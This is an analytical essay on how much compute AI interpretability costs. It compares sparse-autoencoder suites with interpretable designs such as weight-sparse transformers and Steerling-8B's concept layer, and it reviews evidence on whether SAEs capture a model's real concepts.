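The most pessimistic estimate comes from Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 thought it quite likely that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were orders of magnitude too small. They thought finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model did. The version of their paper posted in May 2026 still describes the set of features as incomplete.

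This was a judgement, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Training SAEs with 10 million latents each on 8 billion tokens, at all 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B, would take as much compute as pretraining the model. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents at one layer. Training a dictionary of that size at each of the 9B model's 42 layers, on the residual stream alone, would bring f to 1.1.

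None of this settles whether f rises or falls as models grow. For that, we need to know how the dictionaries and the token counts grow. Suppose a suite has s SAEs in each of L layers, each with M latents and T training tokens. Its training compute is 12nMT × sL. Now write M = cn, where c is the ratio of latents to activation width. A standard transformer has about 12n² weights per layer, so N ≈ 12n²L, and the suite's compute becomes roughly csNT. Dividing by the pretraining compute, 6ND, gives

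f ≈ csT / 6D

If dictionary width grows in proportion to activation width, so that c stays fixed, f depends only on the number of sites per layer and the ratio of SAE tokens to pretraining tokens, not on the size of the model. For the 126 SAEs used above, c is about 37, s is 3 and T/D is 0.001, so the formula gives 1.8%. The direct count was lower, at 1.3%, because Gemma 2 9B has more weights than the 12n²L that the formula assumes. The formula may also be well off for mixture-of-experts models, because the number of weights they activate per token depends on how many experts each token uses as well as on width and depth.

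If dictionaries grow faster than the activations, f rises. If M is proportional to nᵖ and T and D stay the same, f grows as nᵖ⁻¹. The table shows the effect of giving a model ten times as many parameters by increasing its width and depth together, with the same number of sites per layer. This makes its activations 2.15 times as wide.

| Latents per SAE | SAE tokens | Pretraining tokens | Effect on f |
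|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | × 10 | × 0.05 |
| × 2.15 (as activation width) | Unchanged | Unchanged | × 1 |
| × 2.15 (as activation width) | Unchanged | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| × 10 (as parameter count) | Unchanged | Unchanged | × 4.6 |
| × 10 (as parameter count) | Unchanged | × 10 | × 0.46 |
| × 10 (as parameter count) | × 10 | × 10 | × 4.6 |

So far, developers' choices have tended to lower f. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, DeepMind doubled the width of the larger dictionaries, trained the SAEs on the same number of tokens, and pretrained the model on four times as many. At one sparsity setting, the share for those dictionaries fell from 3.6% to 1.3%. But a falling share may only mean that the dictionaries cover less of what the larger model represents. Nobody knows how the number of concepts in a model grows with its size, so we can't tell which row of the table describes constant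 coverage.

Rare concepts are likely to increase the number of tokens needed to train an SAE. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show why in a simplified setting in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. A latent that is active on a fraction ρ of the data gets a training signal scaled by ρ, so ordinary gradient descent learns rarer latents more slowly. If activation frequency falls with rank as a power law with exponent α, the slowest direction in a dictionary of M latents takes at least M^α times as long to learn as the fastest. With α = 0.5, the value in their synthetic data, making the dictionary ten times wider raises this minimum ratio by a factor of 3.2. For Adam, an optimiser that many SAE projects use, the corresponding bound grows only as M^(α/2), so the same widening raises it by a factor of 1.8. These bounds assume idealised conditions and don't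 predict how many tokens a real SAE needs, but they suggest that an estimate is too low if it holds the token count T fixed as the dictionary widens.

With a fixed labeller, each label takes the same compute however wide the model's activations are, while training a latent takes compute in proportion to n. Labelling therefore takes less compute relative to training as models grow, but only while the same labeller remains good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that larger labellers wrote better labels, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 70B. They also expect the inputs that activate a latent to become harder to describe in highly capable models. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which may stay simple even when the inputs don't.

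### Training fewer dictionaries

Neighbouring layers often carry similar information, so training a separate SAE for each layer repeats work. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, instead train one SAE for each group of similar layers. They measure the angles between the activations of different layers, group the closest layers, and choose the fewest groups that keep the layers in each group similar enough.

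If collecting activations takes A FLOP and training one SAE takes B, then replacing L SAEs with G saves the fraction

1 − (A + GB) / (A + LB)

When B is much larger than A, this is close to 1 − G/L. On three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, the method cut training compute by up to half and made reconstruction slightly worse. Ghilardi and colleagues also used the same compute to train a smaller SAE at every layer. Splicing in the group SAEs raised the model's loss by 16 to 21% less than splicing in these smaller SAEs. Fewer dictionaries also mean fewer latents to label, which could save more than the reduction in training does. It isn't clear that the savings would carry over to models many times larger.

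### Adapting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) splice a trained SAE into a model and add small trainable matrices to the model's layers. They train only these matrices, leaving the SAE unchanged, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. On Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss caused by splicing.

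The method is also quick. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE plus adaptation brought the spliced model's loss down to 2.60 in 12 hours. An ordinary SAE took 59 hours, and an end-to-end SAE, which trains directly on the model's predictions instead of its activations, took 37. Reaching a loss of 2.57 took 12 hours with adaptation and 243 hours with an end-to-end SAE. The paper's claim that adaptation is 3 to 20 times faster comes from these comparisons with the end-to-end SAE, a compute-heavy method that large suites seldom use. In the only available comparison with an ordinary SAE, adaptation was about five times faster.

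Adaptation matters most when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as they may want to when tracing circuits. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. But the analysis then describes the adapted model, and may miss whatever the adaptation changed if the developer deploys the original. Deploying the adapted model avoids this problem, but its training then includes a step meant to make it easier to interpret, so the interpretation is no longer purely post hoc.

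### Training on far fewer tokens

The largest reported saving is in training tokens. BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, replaces the SAE encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete to explain each activation, and corrects for the slow learning of rare latents. They tested it at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, against Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width that DeepMind trained on 8 billion tokens.

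After 50 million tokens, BeFOND did better than Gemma Scope on both main tests. The first measures how well a single latent can classify text, averaged over 113 tasks. BeFOND's accuracy was 0.789 and Gemma Scope's best was 0.774. The second, RAVEL, tests whether researchers can change one attribute the model represents without disturbing others. BeFOND scored 0.827 and Gemma Scope scored 0.756.

BeFOND cuts the number of tokens 160-fold, but takes 12 to 14 times as long per token as BatchTopK, a common type of SAE. If Gemma Scope's SAEs train at about BatchTopK's speed, BeFOND cuts computing time around elevenfold. The 50 million tokens don't include the 500 million that the researchers processed before training to work out how to rescale the activations. BeFOND also takes more compute to run, which would be a disadvantage for monitoring. It repeats its calculation about ten times for each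 input, while an ordinary SAE makes one pass through its encoder.

More surprisingly, the ordinary method scored nearly the same as Gemma Scope. BatchTopK, trained on the same 50 million tokens, scored 0.773 on classification and 0.748 on RAVEL. Most of the saving in tokens may therefore not require a new method. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the wide BatchTopK dictionary had a target of about 800 active latents per token, whereas the best Gemma Scope dictionary used 227. Gemma Scope's own scores rise as more latents become active, and a description with 800 parts is harder to read. At a width of 16,000, where the two had similar numbers of active latents, BatchTopK was slightly worse on both tests.

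The tests may also miss the benefit of the extra tokens. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens appears about 800 times in 8 billion tokens but only five times in 50 million. Vafaii and colleagues test rare features on synthetic data, but even the rarest is active about once in 2,000 examples. Billions of tokens look excessive for common concepts, but they may not be for a rare and important one, such as a concept connected with deception in an unusual setting.

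If 50 million tokens were enough to train all 126 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, training them in the ordinary way would take less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. Writing the labels would then take over 80 times as much compute as training the SAEs.

### Reusing dictionaries across versions of a model

Developers often release several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Because these versions share one pretraining run, training a new suite for each would multiply f by the number of versions. Reusing the base model's suite avoids this and works well for Gemma 2 9B. Ghilardi and colleagues cite a similar result for Gemma 1, along with their own earlier finding that initializing one layer's SAE from another layer's SAE in the same model shortens training.

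SAEs trained on a base model don't always work on its chat-tuned version. Chen and colleagues cite research in which this depended on the language model. In another study they describe, SAEs trained on chat data learned a latent for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, did not. A developer who wants to study refusals may therefore need to train at least some SAEs on chat data, even with a complete suite for the base model.

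## How much compute do interpretable designs give up?

An interpretable design's extra compute is part of its training run, so it is harder to separate out than the compute spent on SAEs. Measuring it requires a comparison with a plain model of equal capability. The amount also depends on what the design constrains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort such designs into several groups, including those that make activations, weights or attention sparse and those that change the basic operations. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, learn a function for each connection instead of a single number. Such designs aren't new. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cite transformers from 2022 that used a softmax activation function to make activations sparse.

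Two recent designs have very different reported compute penalties. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers constrain every weight matrix, and OpenAI puts the penalty, k, in the hundreds. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B adds a layer of labelled concepts just before the output, and Guide Labs describes the penalty as small.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues train with AdamW, a standard optimiser, but after each update they keep only the entries furthest from zero in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Each matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, called the density here. The rule also applies to the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers.

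Training starts with all weights in use, and the density falls linearly over the first half of the run (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). A weight set to zero can come back, because the optimiser still computes a gradient for every weight and an update can make it large enough to displace another.

Training this way is unstable without some adjustments. The learning rate has to rise as more weights are set to zero, and the team found it essential to limit the size of each gradient. They also keep at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, which makes neurons less likely to become permanently inactive. Only about a quarter of the activations at each site may be nonzero. One part of the network stays dense: a table of how often each token follows another. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies.

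The models are small and narrow. Most have eight layers and process at most 256 tokens at a time. Their training data is Python code that OpenAI generated with versions of GPT-4, in two parts of 10 billion and 25 billion tokens.

### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

A large part of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty that Gao and colleagues report for their sparse models comes from multiplying by zero. Graphics processors get most of their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The nonzero weights in these models are scattered irregularly, so the tensor cores process blocks that are almost entirely zeros. In the sparsest models, they do about a thousand multiplications for each one that involves a nonzero weight. If the 1,000-fold figure refers to those models, multiplication by zero could account for all of it.

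Skipping the zeros means using the processor's general-purpose cores. On an Nvidia H100, these can do about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. If 1% of the weights are nonzero, the general-purpose cores have a hundredth of the work to do at a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory they should finish six times sooner. In practice, the team found that they are faster only when less than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, presumably because irregular memory access cancels the theoretical advantage. If the running time below that point falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would run about ten times faster than it does on tensor cores. That would help at inference, but it would not be enough to remove a 100-fold penalty.

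Training is harder to speed up. It requires three matrix multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix: one in the forward pass, one that carries the error signal back to the layer's inputs, and one that computes how the weights should change. Only the first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, so even if the other two took no time, training would be only three times faster.

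Reducing density gradually also limits the saving. If density falls from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Sparse kernels (the low-level programs that carry out the multiplications) could then cut training compute by at most a factor of four, however sparse the final model is.

The table lists the main sources of extra compute or memory, with the remedies that Gao and colleagues discuss.

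| Source | Possible remedy | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by zeros | Sparse kernels on general-purpose cores | Helps below about 1% density |
| Multiplying by zeros at higher densities | A regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights | At most twice as fast, usually less |
| Computing the gradient for every weight | Approximate which weights to keep, or choose them less often | Untested, but the team thinks it may work |
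| Storing the optimiser's running averages for every weight | Keep only the important ones, or change the optimiser | Discarding averages made training worse |
| Starting with a dense model | Reduce density within the first few steps | Similar final loss in some tests |
| Neurons that go silent during training | Better ways to restart them | Untested |

Gao and colleagues think these engineering problems can be solved, and say they prioritised research speed over solving them. But they consider one limit fundamental. A chip that handles irregular sparsity must be able to send any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for that takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic circuits. Even specialised hardware would therefore do fewer operations per second on sparse matrices than on dense ones. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency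 of dense networks, and that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible.

The hardware argument is convincing about the speed of each operation. It doesn't establish how large k must be, because k also depends on how many operations a sparse model needs to reach a given capability. If a sparse model needed far fewer useful operations than a dense one, that could offset the slower speed of each one. The range of 100 to 1,000 describes current practice, and nobody has shown how far k could fall.

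The penalty also depends on how much interpretability someone wants. Lowering the density of a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both interpretability and predictions, but takes more compute. Training for longer, the usual way to make a model more capable, generally lowers the loss but makes the circuits larger. Calculating k by matching models on capability alone can therefore hide a loss of interpretability.

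It is also unclear whether the range applies to larger models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They would like to build interpretable models with the capability of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the current penalty applied at that scale, and GPT-3 were the dense model used for comparison, training the interpretable model would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure is about 70 times the pretraining compute of Gemma 2 9B.

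### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Even if a sparse model takes too much compute to deploy, a developer could still use it to study a dense model. Gao and colleagues do this by training the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results. A bridge therefore resembles an SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its latents.

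Three training terms keep the models aligned, in addition to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss:

- The bridges must translate accurately, so one term penalises the difference between the translated activations and the real ones, in both directions.
- The sparse model must be able to take over from the dense one. The researchers run the dense model up to some layer, translate its activations, finish the computation in the sparse model and compare the prediction with the dense model's own.
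- The dense model must be able to take over from the sparse one, which they test in the same way with the roles reversed.

Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at any combination of layers. With L places to switch, there are 2ᴸ combinations, so the team trains only on runs that switch once.

They tried the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In one test, they took a channel in the sparse model that indicates whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark, then shifted its activations by the amount the bridge assigned to the opposite value of that channel. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction. These results come from two hand-picked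 channels in very small models, so they show little more than that the method can work.

Bridges remove the inference penalty, since the developer deploys the dense model. The developer still has to train the sparse model, but that compute counts towards f instead of k. If the sparse model has to be as capable as the dense one, f would be between 100 and 1,000. The highest f among the SAE suites was 0.47, for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B. Gao and colleagues say a full account of a frontier model would take too much compute to be practical. They suggest training bridged models on a narrow set of tasks instead, such as those involving deception or refusal.

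### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Weight sparsity changes every layer of the network. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs leave the transformer's layers unchanged and insert a concept module between the last layer and the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token.

Call the final list of activations h. One part of the module estimates, for each of 33,732 labelled concepts, the probability that the concept is present. Every concept has its own learned direction, and the module adds up these directions, weighted by the probabilities, to form a vector k̂ (unrelated to the design penalty k). A second part does the same for about 100,000 concepts without labels, which the model discovers during training, and gives a vector û. Whatever the two sums fail to capture is a residual, ε:

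ε = h − k̂ − û

The output head then receives k̂ + û + ε. Because the head is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual concepts and the residual. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept by adding or subtracting its direction.

The definition of ε helps explain why the penalty might be small. The three parts always add up to h, so when nobody intervenes, the output head receives the same numbers as it would without the module. The constraint therefore affects the model only through training. One loss term trains the module to detect the labelled concepts, a second to leave little in the residual ε, and a third to keep the labelled and unlabelled parts independent. Training also drops ε at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

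Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual so that the whole prediction had to go through the concepts, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. Any small penalty therefore applies to a version that still has an uninterpreted side channel. A version without the residual would have a higher k.

The module itself adds little compute to Steerling-8B. It holds about 4% of the parameters and, by Madsen and colleagues' formula, takes about 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per training token, or about 3% of the whole model's 5.6 × 10¹⁰. This estimate assumes an activation width of 4,096, which fits their other figures. If the list of concepts stays fixed, the module's share shrinks as models grow, and Madsen and colleagues expect the module to hold less than 1% of the parameters at frontier scale. The share would shrink more slowly if larger models needed longer lists.

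### Do the scaling sweeps show a small, fixed penalty?

Models with the concept module could still predict worse than models without it at equal compute. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models across three orders of magnitude of compute. Two were ordinary next-token predictors, one with the module and one without. The other two were diffusion models that generate text in blocks, again with and without the module. For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each, training smaller models on more tokens. They used a fitted curve to estimate the best model size and loss at each budget, then fitted a power law to the four results.

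They conclude that the concept module shifts the scaling exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the cost of interpretability does not grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent is different from a fixed penalty. Suppose the plain models follow L = aC^(−α) and the models with concepts follow L = a′C^(−α′). Finding the budget at which a plain model reaches the same loss gives

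k = (a′/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − α′/α)

If the exponents differ, k changes with compute. In both pairs, the exponent is steeper with the concept module, so under the formula k falls as models grow.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in k for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.060 | 0.070 | 3.2-fold |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 12-fold |

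The fits therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but their slopes aren't reliable, because extending them far enough would bring k below 1, meaning that the interpretable models would need less compute than plain ones. The likely cause is that the smallest models do worse than they should. Madsen and colleagues also attribute part of their error in predicting Steerling-8B's loss to this. Every model had the same list of 33,732 concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of the total in a network with 10 million parameters.

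The same distortion made the estimates for models with concepts unreliable at the smallest sizes, so the team gave those families slightly higher budgets than the plain ones. The fitted minima in a pair therefore don't all fall at equal compute, and comparing them requires interpolating between budgets. Individual runs could also differ from their target budget by up to 15%.

Fits that include a floor for the loss are even less certain. For the next-token predictors, the estimated floor is 1.86 without concepts (90% interval 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with them (0.49 to 1.59), so the intervals barely overlap. The two floors should be about the same, because the floor is meant to represent how unpredictable the text is and both families were tested on the same kind of text. For the diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to conclude much about large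 models.

The exponents determine how k changes, but its value also depends on a and a′, the heights of the two curves. The table of fitted results lists the exponents and floors but not a and a′, so it isn't enough to calculate k.

Extrapolating to Steerling-8B doesn't supply one either. The better of the two predictions of its loss was off by 4%. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but it is equivalent to about a factor of two in compute, which is too rough to distinguish a k of 1 from a k of 2. Some of the error may also be unrelated to the concept module, since Steerling-8B was trained on a different mixture of text from the models in the sweeps.

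The sweeps are decent evidence that the penalty doesn't climb steeply with scale, at least for a module with a residual, but much weaker evidence that it is small. Guide Labs also has an interest in a low figure, because it was testing its own design.

### Comparisons with other open models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. They report that it comes within about 10% of these models' average benchmark score, although each of the others used 2 to 16 times more training compute. This comparison doesn't give a value of k, because it doesn't hold capability equal or isolate the effect of the concept module.

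Steerling-8B averages 51.6 over seven benchmarks. The six other models average 57.8, ranging from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 7B and reportedly used at most half as much compute. Taken literally, that would put k below one half, as if the interpretability constraint had made training twice as efficient.

Differences in training data are a better explanation. After its main training run, Steerling-8B was trained on another 150 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4. LLaMA2 7B scored 13.1. Without the two mathematics benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 61.8, below LLaMA2 7B (64.0) and DeepSeek 7B (64.3), the two models it beats when those benchmarks are included.

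The comparison may also make the concept module look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues trace several of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to ordinary training mistakes. They hid too many tokens late in the run, which lowered scores on tests of knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code at first. A plain model trained with the same mistakes would presumably have been weaker too.

The result also depends on the stage of training. After each developer trained its model to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, about 26% behind the 45.4 average of the five other models in that comparison, instead of 10% behind. Much of the difference may come from how thoroughly each developer did this training.

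One smaller experiment does isolate a single part of the design. The team added four short training phases of about 400 million tokens each to teach the model to respond when users strengthen a concept. They ran a 10-billion-token test with and without these phases, keeping everything else the same. The average over five benchmarks was 51.9% with the phases and 52.0% without, so this part of the design barely reduces capability. In the full run, the phases added about 0.1% to the training tokens.

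### Labelling the training text

The developer needs to know which concepts appear in the training text before it can train the concept module. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable set of labels, so they built a pipeline called Atlas to produce one. Atlas runs before training, and its compute isn't included in the 7.6 × 10²² FLOP they report for Steerling-8B. That compute still belongs in k because the design can't work without it.

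They first split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. They then used Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, to give each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags. They chose this model mainly because it kept to the required format. They grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. After discarding about 17,000 incoherent clusters, they had the model name the rest and merged near-duplicates.

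Running a 24-billion-parameter model over the whole training corpus would have taken about as much compute as training Steerling-8B, so the team instead trained a small annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. Its main component is Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters. The annotator then labelled all 1.5 trillion tokens, in 11 billion chunks.

The table estimates the compute for each step at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 for training. It assumes 200 tokens per chunk, and 300 tokens for each quality check by a 24-billion-parameter judge.

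| Step | Model size | FLOP | Share of Steerling-8B's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging 44 million chunks | 24 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% |
| Checking 38 million tags and labels | 24 billion (assumed) | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% |
| Training the annotator, one pass | 0.6 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% |
| Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.6 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.4% |

The total is a little under 4% of the training run. Tagging is the least certain entry, because every request also includes instructions and produces an answer. If each request and its answer came to 1,000 tokens, tagging would take 2.8% and the total would be about 6%. The estimates leave out discarded attempts and clustering, which takes little compute.

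For a single model of this size, the labels therefore add about as much compute as the concept module does, or somewhat more. A developer who trains several models on the same text can divide the labelling compute among them. Labelling compute also falls as a share of training compute as the model grows, if the same annotator remains good enough, because labelling a token takes 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP regardless of the size of the model trained on it. That would be 20% of the training compute for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.3% for one with 70 billion.

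### The diffusion backbone

The paired sweeps hold the type of model fixed, so they don't measure any penalty from building Steerling-8B as a diffusion model. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly for interpretability. To measure how much a word in the input matters, they compare the model's output with its output when that word is missing. A diffusion model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. An ordinary next-token predictor has no such training, so its output when a word is masked may be meaningless.

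If the alternative is a plain next-token predictor, k should also include any compute lost by choosing diffusion. That amount can't be estimated from the sweeps because the two types of model have losses that aren't comparable.

The difference at inference is easier to estimate. For its benchmarks, Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each forward pass covers the whole block but settles only one token, so the model processes 64 positions for every token it generates, while a next-token predictor that stores its earlier results processes one. Generation therefore takes about 64 times as many FLOP. The difference in time should be smaller, because next-token generation often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle. A diffusion model can also settle several tokens per pass, possibly with worse results.

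The diffusion backbone causes this penalty, so a developer can avoid it by attaching the concept module to a next-token predictor, as Madsen and colleagues did in their sweeps. That version still breaks a prediction down into concepts, but it lacks the trained representation of a missing word.

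## Do the two routes deliver the same understanding?

Comparing the compute spent on post-hoc interpretation with the penalty for an interpretable design only makes sense if both routes give a developer roughly the same understanding, and they don't appear to. A suite of SAEs provides a dictionary of directions with approximate labels. A weight-sparse transformer provides small circuits for particular behaviours, and Steerling-8B splits each prediction into contributions from concepts. Researchers have tested these with different measures, so there is no common score for ranking them, and some of the tests are easy to pass.

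### How much of a model one dictionary captures

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

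They proposed this measure because the usual one makes SAEs look too good. Researchers usually set the activations at the site to zero, measure how much the loss rises, and report the share of that rise that the SAE avoids. The same SAE scores 98.2% on that scale. But zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Under the power law used earlier to convert loss into compute, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss 12 to 15% higher. If that increase is only 1.8% of the increase from zeroing, then zeroing must raise the loss to roughly eight or nine times its normal value.

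The 10% figure applies to one SAE at one site, on passages of 64 tokens. Errors compound when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as happened with the seven in Llama-3.1-8B. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, so the dictionary could be missing a concept that matters in one conversation in a million without affecting the average.

Splicing also allows a rough comparison with interpretable designs. A developer could deploy the spliced model, so that everything passing through that layer was encoded as latents. This model would have taken ten times the pretraining compute of a plain model with the same loss, a design penalty of about 10 for expressing a single layer as latents.

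A bigger dictionary would help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as a power law in the number of latents, and that the law fits much better when it includes a minimum error that extra latents can't remove. They suggest that this remaining error may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error.

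The nearest later equivalent is the replacement model in Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues reported that their largest replacement model for the 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. That match rate can't be converted into a share of compute. In their later work on weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues point out that circuit tracing with transcoders doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does, and that the connections it finds between latents are so noisy that analysts have to work one prompt at a time.

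An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately without helping anyone understand them. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, it could memorise every activation and reproduce it perfectly, but its latents would explain nothing. A milder version of this conflict occurs in practice. When the OpenAI team let more latents be active at once, latents matching concepts they had listed in advance became easier to find, but latents became harder to describe by the text patterns that activate them.

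Labels can also mislead. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", including many where the latent was inactive. Overly broad explanations like this are a bigger problem in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Nobody has a correct list of the concepts in a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from directions they already knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of SAE on these activations, giving each SAE the correct total number of latents and the correct number active at a time.

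When every direction appeared equally often, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions, while the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

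OpenAI used TopK for GPT-4, which is encouraging, but Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, one of the three types that did badly. How much this matters for real models depends on how tightly they pack their concepts. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 directions per dimension and made them occur independently. Concepts in real models may be easier or harder to separate.

The second part of the study used real activations, mostly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The team compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. In one, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random and the directions learned. In the third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

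| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Classifying text with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one attribute, RAVEL (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

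Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is mostly true of the baseline whose directions could move, but that baseline had more freedom than its description suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction that reaches 0.6 can have learned a good deal. The two stricter baselines did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

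In classification, by contrast, random directions did as well as learned ones, apparently because a dictionary with 73,728 latents will contain some that correlate with almost any topic by chance. A high score on this test is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

This also affects the compute comparison. The evidence that 50 million training tokens might work as well as 8 billion came only from these two kinds of test, classification with a single latent and RAVEL. If random directions match trained ones on the first and get most of their score on the second, equal scores can't show that the extra training was wasted. A developer could cut f a hundredfold and keep the same scores but lose much of the understanding.

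Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They trained their SAEs on only 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what most of Gemma Scope's SAEs received, and longer training might widen the gap between real and handicapped dictionaries.

A related 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs fitted to an untrained transformer produced latents that scored about as well on automated labelling as those from a trained one. Text has structure of its own, and some of it survives a pass through random weights. A latent with a sensible label may therefore describe the text and have little to do with what the model learned.

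### Linear probes, and what SAEs add to them

Much of the practical case against SAEs comes from comparing them with linear probes, which are simpler. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using examples they have labelled. A probe for one concept needs only a single direction, so it uses negligible compute compared with an SAE with thousands of latents.

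In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on raw activations with classifiers restricted to a handful of SAE latents, testing how well each recognised harmful intent in users' requests. The probes did very well, including on kinds of requests absent from their training data, but the SAE classifiers generalised noticeably worse. The team, which had built Gemma Scope the year before, responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which SAEs gave disappointing results on practical tasks.

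The comparison is fair for anyone who wants to detect a concept they can already name. But a probe finds only what its builder looked for, and its accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so its main use is suggesting concepts nobody had listed.

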